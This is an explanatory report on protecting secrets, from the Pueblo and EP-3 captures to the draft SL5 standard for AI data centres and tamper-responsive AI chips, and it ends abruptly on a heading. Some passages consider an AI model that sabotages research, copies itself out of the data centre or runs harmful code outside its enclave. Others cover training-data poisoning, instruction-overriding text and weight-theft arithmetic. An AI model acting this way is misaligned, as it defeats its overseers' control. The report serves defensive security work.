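At 9:05 a.m. local time on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with the EP-3 over the South China Sea. The EP-3 fell more than 8,000 feet before the pilot regained partial control. The mission commander told the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch in the sea and begin destroying classified material. He then decided to land at a Chinese airfield, but most of the crew did not hear this. They were wearing tight helmets in a very noisy cabin, and few had plugged into the intercom because they needed to move around. Some realised they were landing only when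 they saw land through a window.

The misunderstanding mattered because the squadron's plan had different instructions for landing and ditching. The crew had to destroy everything before a landing in hostile territory, but if the aircraft was going to ditch in water deeper than 6,000 feet, they were to let the material sink with it. The officer responsible for communications intelligence expected to ditch and decided not to throw the material out, so the crew stowed it in a cabinet. Several people thought this was wrong, but none objected. After the landing, nobody told the mission commander that the material was still on board, and he left the aircraft believing only scraps remained.

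Another officer disposed of the keys more successfully, throwing them out of a hatch over the wing while three people held on to him so that he would not be sucked out. He had also been swinging the aircraft's only axe, a dull hatchet about 40 centimetres long, so he was too busy to supervise anyone else. Some of the crew battered equipment with the metal box containing the keys until the box burst open, then lost time gathering up its contents.

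The most sensitive items left behind were two portable computers. One could decode the data that radars and weapons exchange, and the other held software for analysing signals, including its source code. The crew had thrown the first on the floor and stowed the second undamaged. Engineers later dropped, struck and stamped on similar computers, but never did enough damage to rule out recovering the data. When China returned the aircraft, the hard drives of both computers were shattered. The EP-3 assessment team believed that the Chinese had copied the data before destroying the drives.

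The damage to US communications was low mainly because the designers of cipher equipment assume that an enemy will eventually capture it. The crew erased the keys in the 16 cipher devices still on board, and NSA had almost all the other keys replaced within 15 hours. The exception was a worldwide satellite navigation key, which had 250,000 users and took until 12 April to replace. The crew had torn up the remaining paper keys by hand, but American experts showed that they could reassemble pieces torn in the same way.

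The team concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and called its overall performance in protecting the material "poor". CBS News reports that a separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew, though it too recommended regular drills. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the crew did badly at a task that few of them had ever practised. Eight of the 24 reported no training in it. Their preparations for bailing out, which they had rehearsed often, went largely to plan.

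### Why the last resort failed

Both crews had far too much to destroy. The Pueblo had 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment on board, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). To destroy them all in 40 minutes, the crew would have had to destroy one every four or five seconds. Much of the material on board was not needed for that patrol. The ship had four cipher machines for which it no longer carried keys, and some 3,500 messages about North Vietnam. NSA concluded that the damage to US cryptography would have been negligible if the crew had carried only authorised material and practised destroying it.

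The EP-3 carried nearly a month's worth of keys for dates after its scheduled return, and notes on India and the Persian Gulf. Nobody had a full list of the files on its computers. Leaving unnecessary material at home requires no equipment or courage in an emergency, but someone has to check for it before every mission.

After the Pueblo's capture, a Navy court of inquiry recommended courts martial for the captain and the officer in charge of the intelligence detachment, partly for failing to train their men to destroy classified material, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Neither man stood trial. The EP-3's crew were no better prepared 33 years later, although their squadron's rules required at least one destruction drill per deployment. The EP-3 assessment team blamed this on "systemic complacency" in the organisations that sent the crew out.

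Practice would not have solved the problem of when to start. Physical destruction is irreversible, so an officer who orders it too early ruins the mission for nothing if the attackers turn away. This may explain the delay on the Pueblo, though the reviews do not give the officers' reasons. The EP-3 crew had to regain control of the aircraft and prepare to bail out before they could start destroying material.

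Hasty destruction can also endanger the crew. On the EP-3, someone destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists along with the classified papers. Someone else cut power to a satellite radio, which erased its frequencies, and the crew couldn't report from the ground until an officer remembered the right one. A good plan therefore has to specify what to keep until the end as well as what to destroy first.

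### Erasing the key instead of the data

The EP-3's cipher equipment was easy to protect because its secrecy depended on a short key. The assessment team recommended a similar approach for the rest of the aircraft's secrets. If a computer encrypts everything it stores, its owner can make all of it unreadable by destroying only the key. This technique, called cryptographic erasure, applies the zeroization used in hardware security modules to any amount of data.

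The alternative is to overwrite the data itself. A disk that holds 2 terabytes and writes 1 gigabyte per second needs

2,000 gigabytes / 1 gigabyte per second = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

Air Force surveillance aircraft of the time already had a command to overwrite all their disks, but it took about three hours, longer than the EP-3 took to land after the collision. The Air Force hoped to reduce this to less than 30 minutes. Erasing a 256-bit key, only 32 bytes long, takes a small fraction of a second.

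Erasing the key is also much safer than overwriting the data if the process is interrupted. Captors who stop the overwriting halfway get half the data, but if they somehow stop the erasure of a 32-byte key halfway, they still have to guess the other 16 bytes, which have 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of these per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

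NIST, the US government's standards agency, covers the method in its guidance on wiping storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The draft (NIST, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so whether a method is good enough depends on who might try to recover the data. The final version (NIST, 2025), released that September, includes guidance on which kinds of key are suitable, how to erase them and when it may be acceptable to manage them outside the device.

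Cryptographic erasure works only if no unencrypted copy of the data survives. It would not have protected the paper on the Pueblo or the notes and unencrypted tape on the EP-3. A disk that held data before its owner turned on encryption may still contain readable remnants. A running computer also keeps the key and some decrypted data in its working memory, so the crew has to clear the memory, normally by cutting the power.

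The captors must also not obtain another usable copy of the key, whether on paper, on a second device or in someone's memory. A password that unlocks the key is especially risky because interrogators can demand it. The Pueblo's technicians gave North Korean interrogators detailed explanations of the cipher machines. NSA estimated that this saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. If the key is random and no crew member has seen it, the crew cannot reveal it under interrogation.

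The encryption must also be sound. Captors can keep a disk for decades while they wait for someone to find a flaw in the cipher or in the way the computer generated its keys. A ship's secrets may be worthless by then, but some last longer. Changing the key after the capture does not help, because the captured disk is still encrypted with the old one.

An owner who keeps a copy of the data somewhere safe can decide to erase much more easily. The EP-3 assessment team recommended leaving exact backups on the ground for every mission. After a false trigger, the crew would then be unable to use the data for the rest of the flight, but they would permanently lose only what they had collected since take-off. They could therefore erase the key at the first sign of trouble instead of waiting for gunfire.

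### Electronics that shatter or dissolve

Cryptographic erasure protects data but leaves the hardware intact. When China returned the EP-3 computer that decoded weapons signals, two specialised circuit boards were missing, and erasing a key would not have kept their design secret.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR) in 2013 to deal with this kind of problem. It aimed to develop electronics that work normally until someone triggers them, then break up or dissolve. One intended use was in sensors that troops scatter over a battlefield and cannot collect afterwards.

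In 2015 engineers from PARC, a Xerox research laboratory, demonstrated a chip on glass treated to hold great internal stress. A laser triggered a small heater, which cracked the glass, and the released stress shattered both the glass and the chip. Researchers led by John Rogers at the University of Illinois had earlier made thin silicon circuits with magnesium wiring that dissolve in water.

These demonstrations showed that the physics works, but neither technique is publicly known to have reached military use. Dissolving would be little help to a crew with dry computers and only half an hour to destroy them. Shattering is fast enough, but the glass would have to withstand years of heat and vibration without breaking by accident. A false trigger would also destroy hardware mid-mission, whereas after an accidental key erasure, a crew with a backup can load a new key and restore the data when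 it gets home.

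## The draft Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres

The Pueblo and the EP-3 carried many small secrets to places where an opponent could seize them. An AI company's most valuable secret is one very large file, its model weights, and the company can choose where to keep it and plan its protection years ahead. But it cannot lock the weights in a safe between uses, as IANA does with the root key, because its chips use them all day.

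In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists, published the first draft of a Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) places the model weights in the innermost of several nested networks and physically limits how fast data can leave that network. Thiergart and colleagues updated the text on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number, 0.1.

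### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

The name "Security Level 5" comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should also stop criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations, which even those states rarely carry out.

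To decide which defences belong to which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method the defence blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker kinds of attacker and higher for states, so only Levels 4 and 5 need defences against them.

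The scores are least certain at the top of the scale. Experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, and many national security specialists told RAND that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. A list of known methods also omits those that only the attackers know.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) first identify the losses the owner cannot accept, then look for constraints that prevent them, and list threats only afterwards. The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data fits this approach because it slows a thief equally however the thief got in.

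### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

The opponent in the draft is a team of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. They spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND warns that price estimates for single attacks are misleading for such opponents, because they already own most of the tools and can reuse them.

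A billion-dollar budget for stealing a model looks excessive next to the training costs that RAND cites, a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state that could train an equivalent model for those amounts would have little reason to spend more on theft. The larger budget makes sense if the state lacks the chips or methods to train its own, or if the model is worth far more than it cost to train.

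Thiergart and colleagues expect the latter. Their main use case is a company whose models can almost do AI research without people. They think that by then the models' research inside the company will be worth more than what customers pay to use the models.

The engineering also depends on this forecast. RAND's 2024 report assumed that customers would reach frontier models online, which limits how far a company can isolate the models. The SL5 draft covers only development, training and internal use, so its network can be disconnected from the internet. A company that also sells access to the same model would need a second copy of the weights outside that network, where it would be easier to steal.

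The draft also considers an AI model to be a kind of insider if it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre. Many defences against states would hinder such a model too, but version 0.1 contains none designed specifically for it.

### From the fence to the chip

The outermost layer is an ordinary guarded site with fences, access controls and restricted areas, which should reveal intruders before they reach anything important. If protected material is accessible outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. The inner walls and doors must then delay an intruder for more than five minutes plus the time guards take to decide the alarm is real, according to the inequality from Y-12.

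The next area is the Red Zone, which is shielded and follows the US government's rules for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure, like the barrier around the exclusion region in a nuclear weapon. Shielding blocks radio signals, and equipment on the power supply stops outsiders from inferring the computers' activity from the current they draw. People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone following behind. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. The rest of the building can be a Black Zone, which has no network path to the protected information.

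The SL5 Network consists of computers in Red Zones and has no cable or other connection to any outside network, so no setting could let a model out by mistake, as one did at OpenAI in September.

However, the SL5 Network may span several sites, including offices in other cities, so that researchers do not have to live near the data centre. Encrypted links join the sites. The airgap therefore depends partly on cryptography, because an attacker who defeated the encryption on one of these links would be inside the network without having physically entered any site.

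The Weight Enclave is a smaller isolated network inside the SL5 Network. It contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run or adjust a model, or to study its internal workings. Each enclave must fit in one facility. Its racks have their own shielding, which should weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. In open space, that would shorten a signal's range by a factor of 100,000. The monitor-cable signal that Sun and colleagues received at 87.5 metres could then be received only within a millimetre, though a real rack has doors and cable openings that leak.

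The last boundary is the accelerator, the specialised chip that does a model's calculations. Data should reach it encrypted, become readable only inside it and leave encrypted, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding server cannot read the weights. Today's chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft also requires tamper protection for the chips.

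| Boundary | What crosses it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Red Zone wall | People and equipment | Two authorised people present, escorts for everyone else, inspection of critical hardware |
| SL5 Network, from outside | Training data, code and other files | Separate staging area, automatic screening, human review of suspicious items |
| SL5 Network, between sites | Everyday traffic | Two encryptors in series |
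| Weight Enclave, inwards | Requests and code | Testing and a signature for all code |
| Weight Enclave, outwards | Answers and results | Bandwidth cap |
| Between two Weight Enclaves | Anything too large for the cap, such as weights | Encrypted drives |
| Accelerator | Weights and data | Encryption until they are inside the chip |

Incoming data is the weakest point in this table. An attacker can plant training data that gives the finished model a hidden flaw, or write text that makes a model disobey its instructions. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for both but concede that the best available methods do not stop a sophisticated attacker.

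There is too much training data for people to check it all. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 14,000 years to read that much text. Human reviewers therefore see only what the automatic filter has flagged, or a sample of it.

### Two people, signed code and two encryptors

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a designated custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a key between the two people.

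RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent on the company's staff. The two-person rule means that a state using these methods must recruit two people instead of one. This is harder, but the two recruitments are not independent, because a state that has found one way to corrupt the staff can use it again.

Code for a Weight Enclave must pass testing and receive a digital signature, which the accelerators check before running the code. Stuxnet got past a similar check by using other companies' certificates, so the signing key needs protection as strong as the enclave's. A signature also shows only that somebody approved the code, possibly by mistake.

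Pieces of code that are each correctly approved can still be dangerous in combination. An attacker who controls a server might call permitted operations in an unexpected order to extract data, just as insiders could with the permitted commands of a bank's security module. The chip could defend against this by checking the sequence of operations as well as each signature, as in Ascend-CC, a chip architecture described in 2024. Alternatively, the company could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, separately or together. This requires no help from the chip's manufacturer, but makes the company's own software harder to write.

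The rules are much looser outside the enclave. Researchers can run unreviewed code in the wider SL5 Network if they confine it to a machine with few privileges, and AI models can do the same with experiments they have designed. A model in the enclave can therefore write a program that runs outside it. If the model is trying to cause harm, the restrictions on that machine have to contain the program, because the enclave's defences no longer can.

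On each link between sites, traffic passes through two encryptors in series, made by different companies, so that if one has a flaw, the other should still protect the data. Having different suppliers is only moderate evidence that the encryptors' flaws are independent, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. If both use the same cipher, for instance, a weakness in it defeats both. If a failure of either encryptor stops all traffic, adding the second also nearly doubles the link's downtime. One question the draft leaves open is how to provide spares without creating a way around the encryption.

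### The bandwidth cap

Covert channels are usually too slow to carry large files. The SL5 draft also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave through the legitimate channel, so that the weights would take too long to steal even if every other defence had failed and nobody had noticed.

Let W be the size of the weights, C the cap and b the number of bytes in one token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The time T needed to steal the weights and the rate R at which the enclave can send out text are

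T = W / C and R = C / b

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second. Then

T = 2 × 10¹² / 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days

At 4 bytes per token, the same cap allows 25,000 tokens per second, or more than two billion a day. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, 500 copies can work at once and send out everything they write.

The draft leaves each organisation to choose its own figure for the cap, to suit its models and opponents. The table shows the effects of different choices.

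| Cap per second | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Tokens per second | Copies writing at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes | 231 days | 25,000 | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 2,500 | 50 |
| 1 kilobyte | 63 years | 250 | 5 |

Lowering the cap by a factor of ten makes the theft take ten times as long, but it also cuts the capacity for useful work to a tenth. Multiplying the two formulas gives T × R = W / b, which does not depend on C. At any cap, the weights can be stolen in the time the enclave would take to send 500 billion tokens.

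The company can ease this trade-off by sending less data out of the enclave. A reasoning model generates long reasoning text before it answers, and the enclave can discard this text and send only the answer. It can also combine the results of many runs, or send a short plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. If only one token in ten needs to leave, a cap of 10 kilobytes per second supports as much work as a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would if every token left.

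The 231 days are a worst case for the defender, in which the thief uses the whole channel and nobody else gets an answer for over seven months. A thief who hides the weights in a tenth of the normal traffic needs more than six years. The draft also requires the company to monitor how much data leaves and to look for hidden messages, but the cap still works if this monitoring fails.

Whether 231 days is long enough depends on what the company fears. By then a newer model may have made the stolen one less valuable commercially, but a stolen model that could help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous.

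### When the cap fails

The calculation assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the answers the enclave has to send. They say that a company needs other defences where this does not hold. Small models are the obvious exception. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of how countries might check on one another's AI chips, uses the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. If each parameter occupies one byte, sending out the weights takes more than three years at 5 kilobits per second, but about eight days at 100 kilobytes per second, which is 160 times faster.

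A thief can compress the model before sending it out. If the company stores each parameter in 16 bits, rounding to 4 bits shrinks the model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and the thief can send it out in 58 days. The company may also keep the same model in several enclaves, each with its own cap. Thieves who take a different quarter of the compressed weights from each of four enclaves need only about two weeks. A company therefore has to set the cap for the smallest usable version of the model and for all its enclaves together.

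The cap also does not protect secrets that fit into ordinary traffic. An opponent who can collect enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a method known as distillation, and the cap is meant to let answers through. Under the draft, the answers stay in the SL5 Network, so the outer airgap has to prevent this kind of theft.

Research methods are smaller still. A 10-megabyte file, which can hold a great deal of source code, takes under two minutes to transfer out. RAND's 2024 report notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorised. In a separate report, RAND lists 44 ways to steal such algorithmic insights and defines five further security levels for protecting them. A thief who takes the methods rather than the weights still needs chips and data to train a model. But for a state with plenty of both, the methods may be more valuable.

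The encrypted drives that carry weights between enclaves bypass the bandwidth cap. At 100 megabytes per second, a drive can copy 2 terabytes in less than six hours. Drives carried the data in all 17 sets of tools that ESET examined, and here they would be an official route for the weights. A stolen drive is useless without its key, but a 256-bit key can be sent within the cap in a third of a millisecond. Limiting bandwidth therefore cannot protect the key, which has to stay in hardware that never releases it.

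### Designs from RAND and NIST

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a more specialised Level 5 facility, for running trained models but not developing them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. Engineers would use formal methods on the most critical components to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, though the proof would not cover anything the specification leaves out.

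RAND says that organisations can build such a centre today with proven technology. This claim is more plausible for RAND's design than it would be for the SL5 draft, because a centre that only runs finished models can keep its software fixed, whereas researchers constantly change theirs. However, RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototypes, so its claim applies to the components rather than to a working centre. Because the centre would have limited connectivity and admit few people, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

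NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers ordinary AI data centres. It builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divides the computers into four zones. Users and outside networks connect through the access zone, and administrators run the system from the management zone. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the data and models. These zones group equipment by function, whereas the SL5 zones form a series of barriers around the weights.

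| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference centre | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models | Training and running models |
| Outside connections | None | Limited, with data diodes | Through the access zone |
| Scope | Buildings, staff, networks, chips and suppliers | A purpose-built facility | Computing environment only |
| Status | Version 0.1 | Proposal | First public draft |

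NIST leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. It accepted comments on the document until 25 September 2026 and intends it as groundwork for later guidelines, which would be voluntary for private companies. A company could use NIST's analysis to find weak points inside an SL5 Network, but following the analysis would not bring an ordinary data centre to Level 5.

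### Where the companies stand

No AI company is publicly known to have reached Level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the think tank that hosts the taskforce, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice falls short of Level 5 and that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The taskforce has an interest in saying so, but RAND's account of how often state hackers succeed against well-defended targets makes the claim credible. Lisa Thiergart, the draft's lead author, said in a talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, where no enclave protects them.

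Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a method called confidential inference, in which data stays encrypted except on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Anthropic presents it as one component of its efforts to protect its weights. Security chiefs or their deputies at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though according to its acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement.

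The group wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the slow parts are ready beforehand, so version 0.1 covers just those and leaves most routine security to existing standards. Chip designers have to include the security features before a design goes to the factory, so data centres have to ask for them years ahead. Shielded buildings and vetted staff also take time, so a company has to pay for much of Level 5 before it knows whether it will need it.

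Delaying work on Security Level 5 also carries a risk. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national programme to reach the level, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, defences that now seem necessary only against states will be needed against more opponents.

### What isolation costs

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate for their standard. As a rough comparison, Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, mostly to guard stationary material. An AI data centre would also have to buy shielded racks and special chips, and its research would be delayed.

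Some of these delays would affect researchers every day. The draft bans interactive coding in the Weight Enclave, so a researcher studying a model's internal workings cannot type a line, look at the result and try another. Each new piece of code must first be tested and signed. If that takes a day, a 20-step investigation takes 20 working days instead of perhaps an afternoon. Researchers can reduce the delay by preparing better tools in advance or practising on less sensitive models outside, but slow approval encourages shortcuts, as it does with removable drives.

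Training one model at several sites may become impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. A 2-terabyte update would take 231 days to pass through the example cap. If staff carried it on one drive instead, they would need nearly six hours to copy it, plus the journey time and about six more hours to load it at the other end. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites might exchange updates by drive once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Otherwise a company needs one site large enough for the whole training run. A single site would be simpler to guard, but one fire or power failure could stop all the work.

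Vetting is expensive and may still be inadequate. Under the draft, staff fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the two highest levels are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a private employer can consult only the sources the law allows, so the draft expresses doubt that such vetting can stop a determined state. Government help might solve this, but it would give the government more influence over who works at the company. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees.

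Suppliers pose a similar problem. The draft recommends buying from several of them "where feasible", but a company that depends on one maker's accelerators has no second source. A hidden flaw added at the factory would then be a common cause of failure in every enclave. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. Knowing where parts come from narrows the search for sabotage, but someone still has to inspect them.

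The draft leaves some of its central features unresolved. It does not settle whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryptors. It also leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building or only its own rack, and whether Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Sharing would be cheaper, but one fault or one saboteur could then disable several zones at once. Another open question is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

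Another open question is who should certify that a facility meets the standard. In version 0.1, the company's own security chief or site manager does so. Y-12's contractors also assessed themselves, and the site received high ratings until the break-in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards, names sophisticated insiders alongside states as the main threats to these buildings. A company that certifies itself relies on insiders to find weaknesses that other insiders could exploit. Government accreditation would be more independent, but private companies cannot get it on request, and the draft leaves open whether certification without it provides meaningful assurance.

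## Proposed AI chips that disable themselves when opened

The draft Security Level 5 standard calls for accelerators that resist tampering, because the weights become readable inside them. Accelerators on sale today protect data from hostile software and some wiretaps, but their makers do not claim they would withstand a skilled attacker who can take the machine apart. Researchers have proposed sealing each chip in a case that erases its keys, or ruins the chip, if somebody breaks in. They have also proposed chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission.

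### What current accelerators protect

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to keep a customer's data secret from the owner of the computer that processes it. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, they should work even when an attacker fully controls the system's software.

NVIDIA describes how this works on its H100 accelerator. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share the real one with other customers. The server's main processor, from a company such as Intel or AMD, encrypts the virtual machine's memory. To use the accelerator, the virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in a shared area. The accelerator copies the data, decrypts it internally, does the calculation and returns the encrypted result.

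The encryption combines the key with a number that changes for every message. Two identical messages therefore look different, and an eavesdropper cannot record a message and send it again later. A tag attached to each message reveals any alteration.

The H100 also offers attestation. It uses a key fused into the chip to prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA product and to report which firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) it runs. It starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The customer can check all this before sending any data.

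These features make development harder. In the protected mode, the H100 switches off its debugging connections and the counters that programmers use to find slow code, because both could leak information. A separate development mode turns the counters back on.

Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate how much by multiplying the data rate by about 75 operations per byte and dividing by the chip's speed. For the links between H100s, this gives

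900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives about 0.5 per cent for the connection to the server and 11 per cent for the chip's own memory. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently.

Early versions protected only a single accelerator, which is of little use for a model that needs dozens. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that this hardly slows the rack down. In June, a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still listed attestation of a whole rack as one of the new challenges.

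Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. Only one component of NVIDIA's system is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered documents and experiments, and offers only informed guesses about some of the other components.

### What happens when someone opens the server

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 covers "basic" physical attacks, including devices that tap the server's memory or its connection to the accelerator, but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

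In 2025, two studies, WireTap and Battering RAM, used taps of this kind to break the protection of an older type of server memory. A third, TEE.fail, by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, broke the protection of a newer type with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The attacker needs physical access to the server.

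TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys. An attacker with these keys can run an AI workload unprotected while the customer receives apparent proof that NVIDIA's confidential computing is on. This is worse than a leak from one machine, because customers rely on attestation to tell safe machines from unsafe ones. The attack works without breaking into the accelerator because the accelerator's proof of security depends on the main processor.

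Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reports that neither company planned a fix. NVIDIA lists taps on server memory among the attacks that the H100 should withstand, but it relies on the processor makers to protect that memory, and they do not promise to do so.

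Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded building and worries mainly about hackers. It is much less reasonable when protecting model weights that a state wants to steal, since the state may bribe a technician who can open the server, and it makes no sense when the opponent owns the building.

### A second chip in the same sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG for a situation in which countries have agreed to limit AI development but do not trust one another. Each country would keep its chips in its own buildings and could open them at any time. The design puts every accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which checks how the accelerator is used.

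In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The processor can hold back instructions that break the rules. It can also encrypt a model so that only certain other sealed devices can read it, or sign a statement that a training run stayed below a given number of operations without revealing how many it used.

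When many chips work together, they could count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends everything back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when there had been only 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, and attaches the list to the data it sends. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

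The rules can be changed after installation through firmware updates, which a guarantee processor accepts only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them. The processor can also block the accelerator if no update arrives for, say, three months. The whole design would be open source so that every party could look for hidden functions.

If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements. It can optionally also blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator, making the accelerator permanently useless.

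The choice between these responses depends on what the enclosure has to protect. Erasing the keys keeps a thief from reading the weights, but an owner who wants to break the rules can still remove the guarantee processor and load a different model. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure has to ruin the accelerator before the owner can use it without the guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to make a chip disable itself when opened. Capacitors could discharge into the chip at a damaging voltage. This requires no change to the accelerator, so it would suit existing models. Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently when a high voltage reaches them, would be more thorough, but engineers would have to design them into the chip from the start. The most experimental idea is a layer of reactive material that burns the chip's surface. Like the shattering electronics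 that DARPA funded, the capacitors and the burning layer must not go off by accident.

### Seals, sensors and fingerprints

The enclosure can react to tampering in different ways.

| Enclosure | What happens when someone breaks in | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | It shows damage | Inspectors or cameras |
| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger erasure or destruction | A battery |
| Fingerprint-based | The secret key can no longer be recreated | Something essential that only this key can decrypt |

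Tamper-evident enclosures are the easiest to build, since they can use the seals and cameras that already monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but a country cheating on a large scale would have to defeat thousands without a mistake. That reasoning doesn't apply to model weights, because a thief needs to open only one device and a broken seal reveals the theft only after the weights are gone.

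A tamper-responsive enclosure has a conductive mesh and sensors like those in the IBM module that banks used. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one. This also makes false triggers more likely, as it does in rockets.

If each enclosure triggers falsely once in 1,000 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 separately sealed chips would have about 100 false triggers a year. If the response only erases keys, the manufacturer may be able to issue new ones and the owner can reload the model from a backup. If it blows the fuses, the owner has to replace about 100 accelerators a year.

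A fingerprint-based enclosure needs no battery, so it avoids the problem that led ICANN to move away from Level 4 modules. It measures its own unique physical characteristics, such as the exact electrical properties of its mesh, and calculates a secret key from them. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the enclosure can no longer produce the right key.

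But calculating the key may take seconds, during which a fast attack on a running chip could succeed, so the enclosure might still need active sensors. The method is also less suitable for disabling a chip, because losing the key stops the accelerator only if something it needs to run, such as its firmware, is encrypted with that key. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could revive every chip of the same type.

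How well any enclosure would withstand an attack by a state is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a method that takes a laboratory a month per chip would be good enough to steal one model, but far too slow to remove treaty restrictions from 100,000 chips.

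### One chip, one tray or one rack

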